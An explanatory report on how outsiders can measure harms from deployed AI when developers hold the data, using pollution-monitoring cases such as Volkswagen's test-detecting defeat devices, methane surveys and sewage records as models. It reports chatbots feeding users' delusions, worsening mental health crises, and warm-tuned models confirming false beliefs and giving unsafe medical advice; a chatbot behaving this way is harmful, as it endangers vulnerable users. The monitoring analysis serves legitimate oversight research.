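# Independent monitoring of deployed AI harms when developers control the data

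## What does it mean to monitor AI harms from outside?

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what those systems do in use, including conversations, accounts and warnings from their own safety software. These records hold most of the evidence about harm, but outsiders seldom see them. Independent monitoring is the attempt by researchers, journalists, charities or public bodies to measure AI harm despite this limited access. People who monitor pollution have long faced a similar problem, since a factory's operators usually know more than its neighbours about what it emits.

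A researcher might want to know how often a chatbot makes a user's mental health crisis worse. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who before her death at 29 confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. To find other users in her position, the researcher would have to read conversations, and turning a count of these users into a rate would require the total number of users. A list of conversations that the company's software had already flagged would save a lot of reading. The researcher has none of this information, which OpenAI holds as the developer of ChatGPT. For example, when OpenAI's software detects a user who is planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team of company reviewers, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

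The researcher is looking for deployment harm, which means harm to people or institutions that arises from an AI system in actual use. Failures in tests before release are different and a poor guide to deployment harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. Even a good study of model behaviour doesn't measure how many people are harmed. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported research finding that chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to refer the user to help. This finding describes how chatbots respond to people in crisis, but not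 how many such people use them or how many end up worse off. Those are questions of prevalence, which is the share of users or messages that a harm affects in a stated period.

An independent monitor is a person or body that measures a system's harms but does not operate the system and is not appointed or paid by its operator. Much supposedly outside scrutiny fails the condition about pay. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite studies of early AI audits in which developers chose and paid the supposedly external assessors, set the scope of the work, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), evaluators who depend on the deploying company for money reproduce its conflicts of interest. Independence does not guarantee access, however. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*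 (2026) calls for reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, can see its monitoring systems and cost models, and have the authority to publish. That combination is rare. A newspaper reporter is independent but sees very little, while an auditor under contract may see a lot but need permission to discuss it.

An official figure comes from whoever is formally responsible for measuring. This is usually a public authority for air quality but the developer for AI, so official figures on AI harms usually come from self-monitoring, in which the operator that causes a harm also measures and reports it. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, mentioned in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), is an official figure in this sense although it comes from a company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,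 2026) found that the major laws and standards give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that build or deploy the system. This can go wrong even if nobody lies, because a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*).

### The four parts of a measurement

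A claim such as "one user in a thousand comes to harm each week" depends on a definition of a case, an instrument for detecting cases, a sampling frame and a denominator. The sampling frame is the list of people, places or conversations to sample from. The denominator is the total number of users, messages or miles to divide the number of harmful cases by.

Definitions of AI harm differ. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which includes death and serious harm to health that an AI system led to directly or indirectly. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as covering a short list of events, including loss of control of a model that ends in death or injury. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions would not obviously fit on that list. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts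 alleged harms and near misses. None of these definitions helps the researcher studying crises determine whether a chatbot made one worse, because a person may show signs of psychosis in a chat either because the chatbot encouraged them or because the person was already ill.

Someone then has to decide what counts as one case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* is a single incident that covers hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week, based on OpenAI's own estimate. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers seven lawsuits. Adding up the entries in such catalogues therefore counts editors' decisions about what to treat as one case.

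The instrument may be a human reader, a questionnaire or a classifier, which is a program that labels whether a conversation or image shows a given harm. OpenAI also uses AI models to judge millions of real conversations. These models find problems that users complained about, problems revealed only by a shift in tone, and some that apparently no human user had noticed. An outsider could build a similar judge but would have no conversations to run it on. Human readers can review far less. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. Automated monitors also miss problems. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

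The best-known outside count of AI harms shows why a count needs a sampling frame and a denominator. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), *New York Times* reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases show that such crises happen, but they don't give a rate, because the reporters had no list of users from which to sample. Dividing the cases by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time gives one in 16 million, which is worthless as an estimate because nobody examined the other users.

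OpenAI could sample its own traffic, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users (about 560,000 people) and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company wrote the definition, ran the detector and counted the users itself. Its figure doesn't contradict the newspaper's, because OpenAI counted signs of illness and the newspaper counted crises that its reporters could trace. Neither figure shows how many crises the chatbot made worse.

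A single total can also hide harm to a particular group. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of longer sessions, which may reflect healthy interest in adults but dependency in adolescents. A monitor would therefore want the denominator broken down by age.

Who holds each part depends on the product. The table takes one harm for each of three.

| | Chatbot: a worsened crisis | Image generator: a sexual image of a real person without consent | Driverless car: a crash with injuries |
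|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a case | Developer's own guidelines; outside definitions exist but disagree | Criminal law, plus the developer's usage policy | Traffic law and crash-reporting rules |
| Instrument | Developer's classifiers and reviewers | Developer's filters; outsiders can search for images in circulation | Operator's sensors; police, hospital and insurance records |
| Sampling frame | Developer: the conversations | Developer: the log of requests and images | Operator: the list of trips; public bodies: crash records |
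| Denominator | Developer: users and messages | Developer: images made | Operator: miles driven, unless a regulator makes it report them |

The car is the easiest of the three for an outsider to monitor. A crash on a public road leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, and only the mileage has to come from the company. Images fall in between. Some circulate, but many never leave the phone of the person who made them, so Bengio and colleagues find the harm well documented but its prevalence poorly known. Nicholas (2024) warns in *Grounding AI Policy* that researchers who end up holding generated sexual images of children also face significant legal liability. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately, there may be no central log.

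A developer can hold the data on a harm without measuring it. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI had the conversations and the user count, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Puzzling emails from users to the chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the first signs of trouble. This is a fair argument for monitoring even well-meaning companies from outside, because an outsider may ask about a harm that the company does not yet track.

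### Three kinds of information after release

Stein and colleagues sort post-deployment information into three kinds. Integration and usage data show which products contain a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily people use it. The model host, the company whose servers run the model, usually holds these data. Application usage data show what people do with a particular product, and include chat logs and the purpose of each request. The application's developer normally has these. Impact and incident data describe effects on people and society, including accidents and near misses. Stein and colleagues think observation is usually the better source for this third kind.

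Different companies can hold different parts of the data. The language-learning firm Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives its learners' usage data and the model host also processes it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider.

Outsiders have the best access to impact and incident data, which they can gather from lawsuits, news reports, surveys and medical records, although only the company can count the requests its system refused or the accounts it closed. Their access to integration and usage data is patchy. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released some high-level statistics, but Ziosi and colleagues judge disclosure limited overall. Application usage data are the hardest to get. When Nicholas surveyed the field in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat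 logs with outside researchers. Users can donate their own logs, and EU law gives approved researchers a way to get some platform data. Governments can also subpoena companies, a power ordinary researchers lack. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety.

Stein and colleagues argue mainly for linking these kinds of information, and the question about crises shows why. A chat log records what the software told a person, but it may not show whether the person then got worse, which a family, a doctor or a coroner may know. In Nicholas's more everyday example, a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment may be running a scam or nudging an acquaintance, and the text is the same either way. Even a researcher with every conversation on the server would therefore need to link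 them to outside records, such as hospital admissions, to measure harm.

### Why compare AI with pollution?

Pollution monitoring puts the parties in much the same positions as AI monitoring. A plant that measures its own emissions has an interest in a low number, the harm falls largely on people outside, and the authorities may rely on the plant's figures because they have few of their own. Neighbours who want to check those figures need the same four things as outside monitors of AI: a limit that defines a violation, a sampler, a choice of places and times, and a total of air, water or people exposed. Environmental monitors have argued about all four for decades, so their record is worth reading for anyone starting to monitor AI.

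The comparison has one large weakness, which is that pollution spreads into air and water that other people share, while chatbot conversations stay on private servers. A neighbour can sample the air at the boundary or the water downstream without the plant's help, and the samples contain no private information. As Nicholas observes, even social media are easier to monitor from outside than chatbots are. Perhaps nobody expected TikTok to contribute to children eating laundry detergent pods, but the behaviour was public, so journalists could raise the alarm and health officials could respond. If a chatbot gave children the same advice, it would be much harder to discover.

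Users can't be relied on to notice harm either. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, someone reading one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice a drift that takes months, whereas it may be obvious in the aggregate data that the developer can see.

Giving outside monitors access to chatbot conversations would put users' privacy at risk. People ask chatbots for medical advice, use them as therapists and for sex, and paste in their employers' confidential files. Removing names would not fully protect them, because Sidhu and colleagues cite attacks that recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Companies also have self-interested reasons for refusing access, and Nicholas lists trade secrets and reputation among them. But the privacy objection would hold even if a company had no such motives, and people who test river water for pollution never faced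 it. Methods from pollution monitoring should therefore transfer more easily to AI harms that can be observed in public, such as a crash in the street or a fake image in circulation, than to what a chatbot tells one person in private.

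## How have independent monitors measured undisclosed pollution?

Independent monitors can get around an operator's control of the data by measuring the source in ordinary use, as in road tests of Volkswagen diesel cars; by measuring the pollution that drifts away from it, as in aerial surveys of methane from American oil and gas fields; or by reanalyzing the operator's own records, as with flow records from English sewage works. Residents' tests of tap water in Flint, Michigan, and the US embassy's air monitor in Beijing measured what people drank or breathed rather than what one operator released.

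### Road tests of Volkswagen diesels

A car model has to pass a laboratory emissions test before it can go on sale in the United States. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts 31 minutes and covers about 18 km. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the pattern is public so that an independent party can repeat the test, but that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what their cars will have to do.

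European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and asthma. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether diesels sold in America did the same. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, put the award at about $69,000, well below the roughly $194,000 the team had proposed.

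*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers measured the exhaust of three diesel cars. They rented two and got the third from a private owner, so that no manufacturer could prepare the cars, and they checked each for fault codes. Cars A and B had the same 2-litre engine but different equipment for removing NOx, while car C had a 3-litre engine. The engineers fixed a flow meter to the tailpipe and ran a heated tube from it to a portable gas analyser inside the car. A petrol generator powered the equipment to avoid putting extra load on the engine.

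All of the exhaust passes through the meter, so multiplying the concentration of NOx by the flow of exhaust gives NOx emissions in grams per second. Adding up these emissions over a journey and dividing by the distance gives grams per kilometre. Thompson and colleagues divided this figure by the legal limit of 0.043 g/km to get a "deviation ratio", so a car with a ratio of 10 emits ten times the legal limit.

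They drove set routes through Californian cities, along a highway and up a mountain, most of them at least twice with alternating drivers. Cars A and B also underwent the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
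|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (9.5) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Instrument error could not explain gaps this large. When the engineers ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's own equipment on car B, it read slightly low (0.015 g/km against 0.018). Cold engines could not explain the gaps either, because every road test began with the engine warm, which should have lowered emissions. Car A did emit more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but even on its highway run without a cleaning cycle it emitted 0.41 g/km, more than nine times the limit. Car C showed that a diesel could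 stay close to the limit on most of the same roads.

Thompson and colleagues withheld the makes of the cars and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. They suggested engineering explanations for car B's emissions, such as an undersized catalyst, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. The university later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

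The cars passed in the laboratory because their software could distinguish a test from a normal drive. Contag and colleagues worked out how it did this from the engine computer's code and technical documents that circulate among car enthusiasts, which call the switch an "acoustic condition". The software treated each journey as a possible test at the start and kept emissions low. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, using stored pairs of curves. Each pair marked out a corridor around one or more official tests. A car being tested on rollers stayed inside a corridor, but on the road it eventually left all of them, and the software then switched to dirtier settings. From 2009 some versions also checked the steering wheel, which a driver hardly needs to turn on rollers.

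This design might keep the car running cleanly for longer than necessary on an unusual road journey, but it would not switch the car to dirtier settings during a known test. Volkswagen stood to gain from those settings because recirculating exhaust gas to cut NOx produces more soot, which wears out the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000.

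Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to search for the switch and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions of the engine software. A defeat device is anything that weakens a car's emission controls in normal use without a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine. The engineers who ran the road tests hadn't needed to know how the software worked, because they only had to drive differently from the official test.

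The official response was slow, then severe. Volkswagen learned of the road results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet, but admitted to the defeat device only in September 2015, after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board had investigated and demanded an explanation. The California board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the question, and puts the number of American cars at roughly 482,000. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a later total of about 590,000, which includes cars with larger engines, and records a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Volkswagen's guilty plea covered obstruction of justice for destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. EPA also began screening for defeat devices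 in its own tests.

Three cars could lead to a case about half a million because cars of the same model run the same software, so a fault in one is a good reason to suspect the rest. An investigator could learn much less about other factories by testing three of them. The engineers could only raise the suspicion, however. Establishing how many cars had the device, and that Volkswagen had installed it on purpose, required regulators with the power to demand answers. Outsiders have since become better at detecting such devices. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes test methods that others can reuse, and a study that found multiple likely defeat devices in two more diesel models, the C180 and C200.

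### Methane surveys from the air

Methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines at many sites that outsiders cannot enter. The EPA estimates the national total in an inventory, largely by counting equipment and multiplying by a typical emission rate for each kind. Researchers can check this estimate from an aircraft without the operators' permission. But the two can't be compared directly, because the aircraft's instruments measure methane in the air, while the inventory gives the amount released over time.

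If the aircraft flies through the plume downwind of a site, the conversion works like the tailpipe calculation with the wind in place of the flow meter:

emission rate = excess concentration × wind speed × area of the plume's cross-section

Suppose the plume is 200 metres wide and 100 metres high, and its methane concentration averages one milligram per cubic metre more than that of the air upwind. If the wind blows at 5 metres per second, it carries 100 grams of excess methane past the aircraft every second, or 360 kg an hour.

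Other aircraft fly above the plume and photograph it in infrared. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of the sunlight reflected from the ground, so the missing light shows how much gas lies above each patch. The surveyor adds up the excess gas in the whole plume and divides by the time the wind takes to blow it away:

emission rate = mass of excess methane × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

For example, a plume 500 metres long that contains 50 kg of methane, in a wind of 3 metres per second, implies a leak of about 1,080 kg an hour. If the wind was 4 metres per second, the leak was a third larger. An error in the wind speed therefore causes a proportional error in the estimate, and the wind speed at the height of the plume is often hard to know.

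Many satellites can't distinguish individual sites, so researchers estimate methane emissions using a method called inversion. They start with an assumed map of emissions, use a weather model to predict the methane that the satellite should measure, and adjust the map until the predictions fit the readings. The result depends partly on the starting map, especially where the satellite has few clear views.

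*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated the national total from ground-based measurements at individual facilities, then checked the method against aircraft observations of whole regions. The estimate for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane, about 60% more than EPA's inventory. This was equal to 2.3% of U.S. natural gas production, a rate that *Atmospheric observations suggest methane emissions in north-eastern China growing with natural gas* later applied to Chinese gas. The agreement between the ground and aircraft measurements is the best reason to believe the estimate, because a wind error in the aircraft measurements would not also affect the ground measurements.

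Two studies suggest that the inventory was so low largely because it missed leaks and malfunctions. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, estimated emissions from production sites in the Barnett Shale in Texas by adding up those from every component. Their total was only two-thirds of what measurements of whole sites implied. They concluded that malfunctions and other abnormal conditions accounted for the difference, because equipment that releases a lot of gas by design doesn't do so nearly often enough. An estimate based on typical rates for working equipment misses the gas escaping from a tank with a hatch stuck open. Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, later traced most of the inventory's shortfall for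 oil and gas production to storage tanks and equipment leaks. The official figure could therefore be far too low even if no company hid a leak or knew about one.

The largest survey so far is Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues' *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (2024). It combines 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that produce 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of US gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so Sherwin and colleagues used simulations based on field measurements to add them. Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to 9.63% in another, and emissions averaged about three times the official estimate.

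The survey had to be large because a few sites produce much of the methane. The Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024) quotes Sherwin as saying that roughly 1% of sites produce about half of the emissions in most cases. A random sample of 100 sites would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them, and would then greatly underestimate emissions. Many leaks also stop and start, so a single pass over one well may mislead, but this variation should average out over hundreds of thousands of wells. The survey is therefore much better evidence about a region than about any one company's well.

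The newspaper's headline slightly overstates the finding, though, because the six regions do not cover the whole industry. Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher* reports that estimates for the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado matched EPA's or were lower. This should increase confidence in the method, since an instrument that always read high would have shown an excess there too.

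A later survey by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that also organised the field studies behind Alvarez and colleagues' estimate, found an even larger gap. EDF's *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher* reports losses ranging from less than 1% to nearly 8% across oil and gas basins, after subtracting methane from other sources such as coal mines. Its "four times" and Sherwin and colleagues' "three times" cover different areas, so the difference does not show that leaks grew. In *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities*, satellite and surface readings suggest that methane emitted per unit of gas produced fell steadily over the 2010s, although emissions varied more from year to year than the reported figures did.

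Percentages of gas lost can also mislead. Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methane by the Numbers* that a simple loss rate attributes all the methane to gas production, even at wells that mainly produce oil. As a field's gas production approaches zero, its loss rate approaches infinity, however small its leaks. A region may have a 9% loss rate because it is badly run or just because it produces a lot of oil. This is the denominator problem again, and it persists even though production figures are public.

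EPA has responded more by changing its rules than by imposing penalties. In 2024 it required oil and gas companies to include large abnormal releases in their reports, and it had already created a program for third parties to report very large leaks. But in September 2025 it proposed suspending the companies' reporting until 2034.

### Sewage records in England

Water companies in England have had to monitor their own treated wastewater since 2009, as Geographical's *The whistleblower who says England's pollution watchdog buried the evidence* (2026) explains. They take samples and report the results to the regulator, the Environment Agency, and a bad result can bring a heavy fine.

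A criminal case shows how a company might avoid bad results without altering laboratory readings. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former chief executive of Southern Water and three former colleagues over tests between 2012 and 2017. Prosecutors allege that the company used tankers to remove wastewater from its works, leaving too little flow to sample. A "no-flow" result did not count as a failure, and it ended sampling for the rest of the testing period. *Geographical* reports an estimate that the company may have saved about £45 million in fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the rule was a poor one because it treated a missing measurement as a good result.

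Samples of treated wastewater also can't reveal sewage that never went through treatment. English sewage works may release untreated sewage into rivers during heavy rain, as long as they keep treating the minimum flow their permits set. For years, many of the outlets used for these releases had no monitor to record when they spilled. But the works did record the flow of treated water leaving the site, and Peter Hammond, a retired professor who campaigns for cleaner rivers, realized that these records might reveal the spills.

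In *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning* (2021), Hammond, Suttie and colleagues looked for unreported spills in the daily flow patterns of two treatment works between 2009 and 2020. Normally, the flow rises and falls with people's water use. During a spill the pattern changes, because part of the sewage goes to the river instead of through the works. Hammond and colleagues trained a computer model to distinguish days on which the operator had reported a spill from days without one. They then ran it on 7,160 days for which the operator had reported no spill, and it classified 926 (13%) as spill days.

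Some of the 926 days the program flagged as unreported spills may be false alarms. Given one spill day and one ordinary day at random, the program could tell which was which more than 96% of the time, but that isn't the share of the 926 that were real spills. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary day in twenty, up to 358 of the 926 would be false alarms. That would still leave hundreds of unreported spills, though data from two works can't give a rate for England. Some unreported spills might also have been legal because of rain. Hammond and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing flows with permits, and concluded that both works had probably made illegal discharges.

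The study used the company's own data to check its reporting. It trained a program to recognise spills from those the company had reported, then used flow data collected for another purpose to find where reports might be missing. The same approach could help check no-flow results. It would be very suspicious if the flow record showed a works running dry on sampling days and flowing normally for the rest of the month. But both checks depend on the company recording flow honestly, because it runs the meter.

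In November 2021 the Environment Agency and Ofwat, which regulates water companies' finances, began investigating more than 2,200 treatment works after some companies admitted that they might be breaking their permits. The government promised in July 2025 to end self-monitoring by water companies, but a September 2026 article in *Geographical* still described self-monitoring as a current requirement.

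More accurate monitoring would not help if the regulator ignored the results. Robert Forrester, a former Environment Agency employee, told the magazine that the agency had spent years obstructing investigations and burying evidence. He was unimpressed by ministers' outrage over decade-old events at Southern Water "when nothing is happening right now". These are one insider's claims, and the agency, commenting on the Southern Water charges, said it would "always pursue and prosecute" people accused of serious offences. If Forrester is right, moving the sampling from the companies to the agency would solve only part of the problem, and outsiders would still need the raw records.

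### The nearest equivalents for AI

For a chatbot, the equivalent of renting a car is opening an ordinary account and holding scripted conversations. The researcher should avoid special access arranged by the developer, for the same reason that the engineers did not borrow their cars from Volkswagen. As with the cars, many users share the same software, so a serious fault in a few conversations is a reason to suspect more. But a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the developer can change the model overnight, and there is usually no legal limit to compare the results with. The choice of routes is the hardest part to copy, because anyone can find out how people drive through Los Angeles, but only the developer knows what mix of conversations people have with its chatbot.

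Methane surveyors can estimate total emissions from measurements of the gas because wind carries it from a leak whether or not anyone complains, and wind speed is measurable. Researchers can count public traces of AI harm, such as fake images in circulation, crashes and lawsuits, but no comparable physical relationship lets them convert those counts into a total. For example, publicity may bring more cases to court while the number of people harmed stays the same.

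In theory, Hammond's method looks the most promising for AI, because developers hold far richer records than a sewage works does. An outsider could train a classifier on conversations that a developer has confirmed as harmful, then use it to search the remaining logs for cases the developer missed. But the outsider would first need access to the logs. In England the public can request environmental information from water companies, but people have no comparable right to conversations held by AI developers, which, unlike flow data, are private.

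| Route | Pollution case | Nearest AI counterpart | Where no counterpart exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the source in real use | Road tests of diesel cars | Scripted conversations with a live chatbot through ordinary accounts | A public picture of typical use; usually a legal limit |
| Measure from a distance | Aircraft and satellite surveys of methane | Counts of images in circulation, crashes, lawsuits and hospital cases | A formula that turns traces into a total; any trace of most private conversations |
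| Reanalyse the operator's records | Flow data from sewage works | A search of company logs for harms that the developer did not report | A public right to request the logs |

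## What makes an outside measurement credible?

There are three common reasons to doubt an outside measurement. The instrument may be inaccurate, the funders may have wanted a particular answer, and a factory or a chatbot may behave differently while being measured. The same doubts apply to a company's own figures. Environmental researchers have measured how large these errors can be and tested some ways to reduce them.

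### Inaccurate instruments

The PurpleAir, an outdoor air sensor that costs about $250, estimates the mass of fine particles (PM2.5) from the laser light they scatter. Thousands of American owners share their readings online. Regulators' monitors cost far more, and their standard method is to weigh particles caught on a filter. A cheap sensor can still be useful if someone places it beside a regulator's monitor, records the difference between the readings, and works out a correction.

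Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, developed a correction for PurpleAir readings using 53 sensors at 39 sites in 16 states. They used only sensors whose location local monitoring staff could confirm, because owners sometimes take a sensor indoors or enter a false location to protect their privacy. Each PurpleAir contains two particle counters, and they discarded days when the two disagreed badly. The raw readings were about 40% too high in most of the country.

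Since the sensors tended to be wrong in the same way, one formula could correct them all:

corrected PM2.5 = 0.524 × raw reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

PM2.5 is in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and humidity is a percentage. Suppose a sensor's raw reading averages 40 µg/m³ over a day with 50% humidity. The formula gives 20.96 − 4.31 + 5.75, or 22.4 µg/m³. The US daily standard is 35 µg/m³, so a campaigner who relied on the raw reading might wrongly report a dangerous day. Humidity matters because damp particles scatter more light, so at 80% humidity the formula would give 19.8 µg/m³ for the same raw reading.

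The correction cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from 8 to 3 µg/m³, at sites where the true average was about 9. To check whether the formula would work in new places, Barkjohn and colleagues rebuilt it repeatedly, each time leaving out one state and testing it there. More complicated formulas did no better. Ten of the regulators' monitors also had errors, reading more than 10% higher than the filter method.

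A correction can also fail in conditions unlike those it came from. The original data went no higher than 109 µg/m³. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022) warn in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* that above 300 µg/m³ the raw readings may no longer rise in proportion to the smoke. *Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning* reports that in a two-week test in Colorado, the correction reduced the average gap between the sensors and the reference monitor from 3.62 to 2.03 µg/m³ but lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.64. The corrected sensors were closer to the right level but worse at showing which days were dirtier. The formula performed better in Pennsylvania, where *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* found that a version of it was the most accurate correction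 in rooftop tests of 21 sensors in 2024 and 2025.

For AI, the instrument is often a classifier. Running the outsider's classifier and the company's on the same conversations is the equivalent of placing two monitors side by side. Users could donate these conversations, or researchers could write them. The company would have to release only its classifier's labels for these conversations, not any private chats.

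But neither classifier is a reference monitor, so someone else has to supply the right answers. Clinicians could read each conversation without knowing how either program had labelled it. Suppose they find signs of a crisis in 60 of 1,000 conversations, while the outsider's classifier flags 90 and the company's flags 40. The outsider's count is then 50% too high and the company's is a third too low. Totals aren't enough, because a classifier could flag 60 conversations and pick the wrong ones. Comparing the labels one conversation at a time would reveal this, and might also show that one program makes more mistakes with slang or very long chats. The clinicians will sometimes disagree, so they should report how often. All three parties would have to repeat the comparison after an update to either classifier, or if users began to talk to the chatbot in new ways.

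### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams must recertify every two years, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

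Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new rules. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the colleges', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the colleges checked a sample of these near the end for comparison.

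Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants often reported false readings. They put only 7% of their readings for particles from boiler chimneys above the legal limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a passing figure cost less than taking a real measurement.

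Across all pollutants, the plants' own auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the incentives made the difference, and that the experiment hadn't just attracted more honest auditors.

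Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, perhaps because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

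The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But a central fund might not work as well without the rechecks.

Central funding may not be enough to keep monitors independent, as a later case from China suggests. In 2016 the central government took air monitoring stations from city governments and handed them to six private firms, which it chose and paid. City leaders' promotion depended partly on air quality, so they still wanted low pollution readings. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then gave more of their other contracts to whichever firm ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.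 After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings didn't change. The evidence of collusion is indirect but fairly persuasive, because the rise in contracts appeared only among city leaders young enough to be promoted. A rough calculation suggests that, in cities with such contracts, collusion cancelled at least 65% of any improvement from the reform.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

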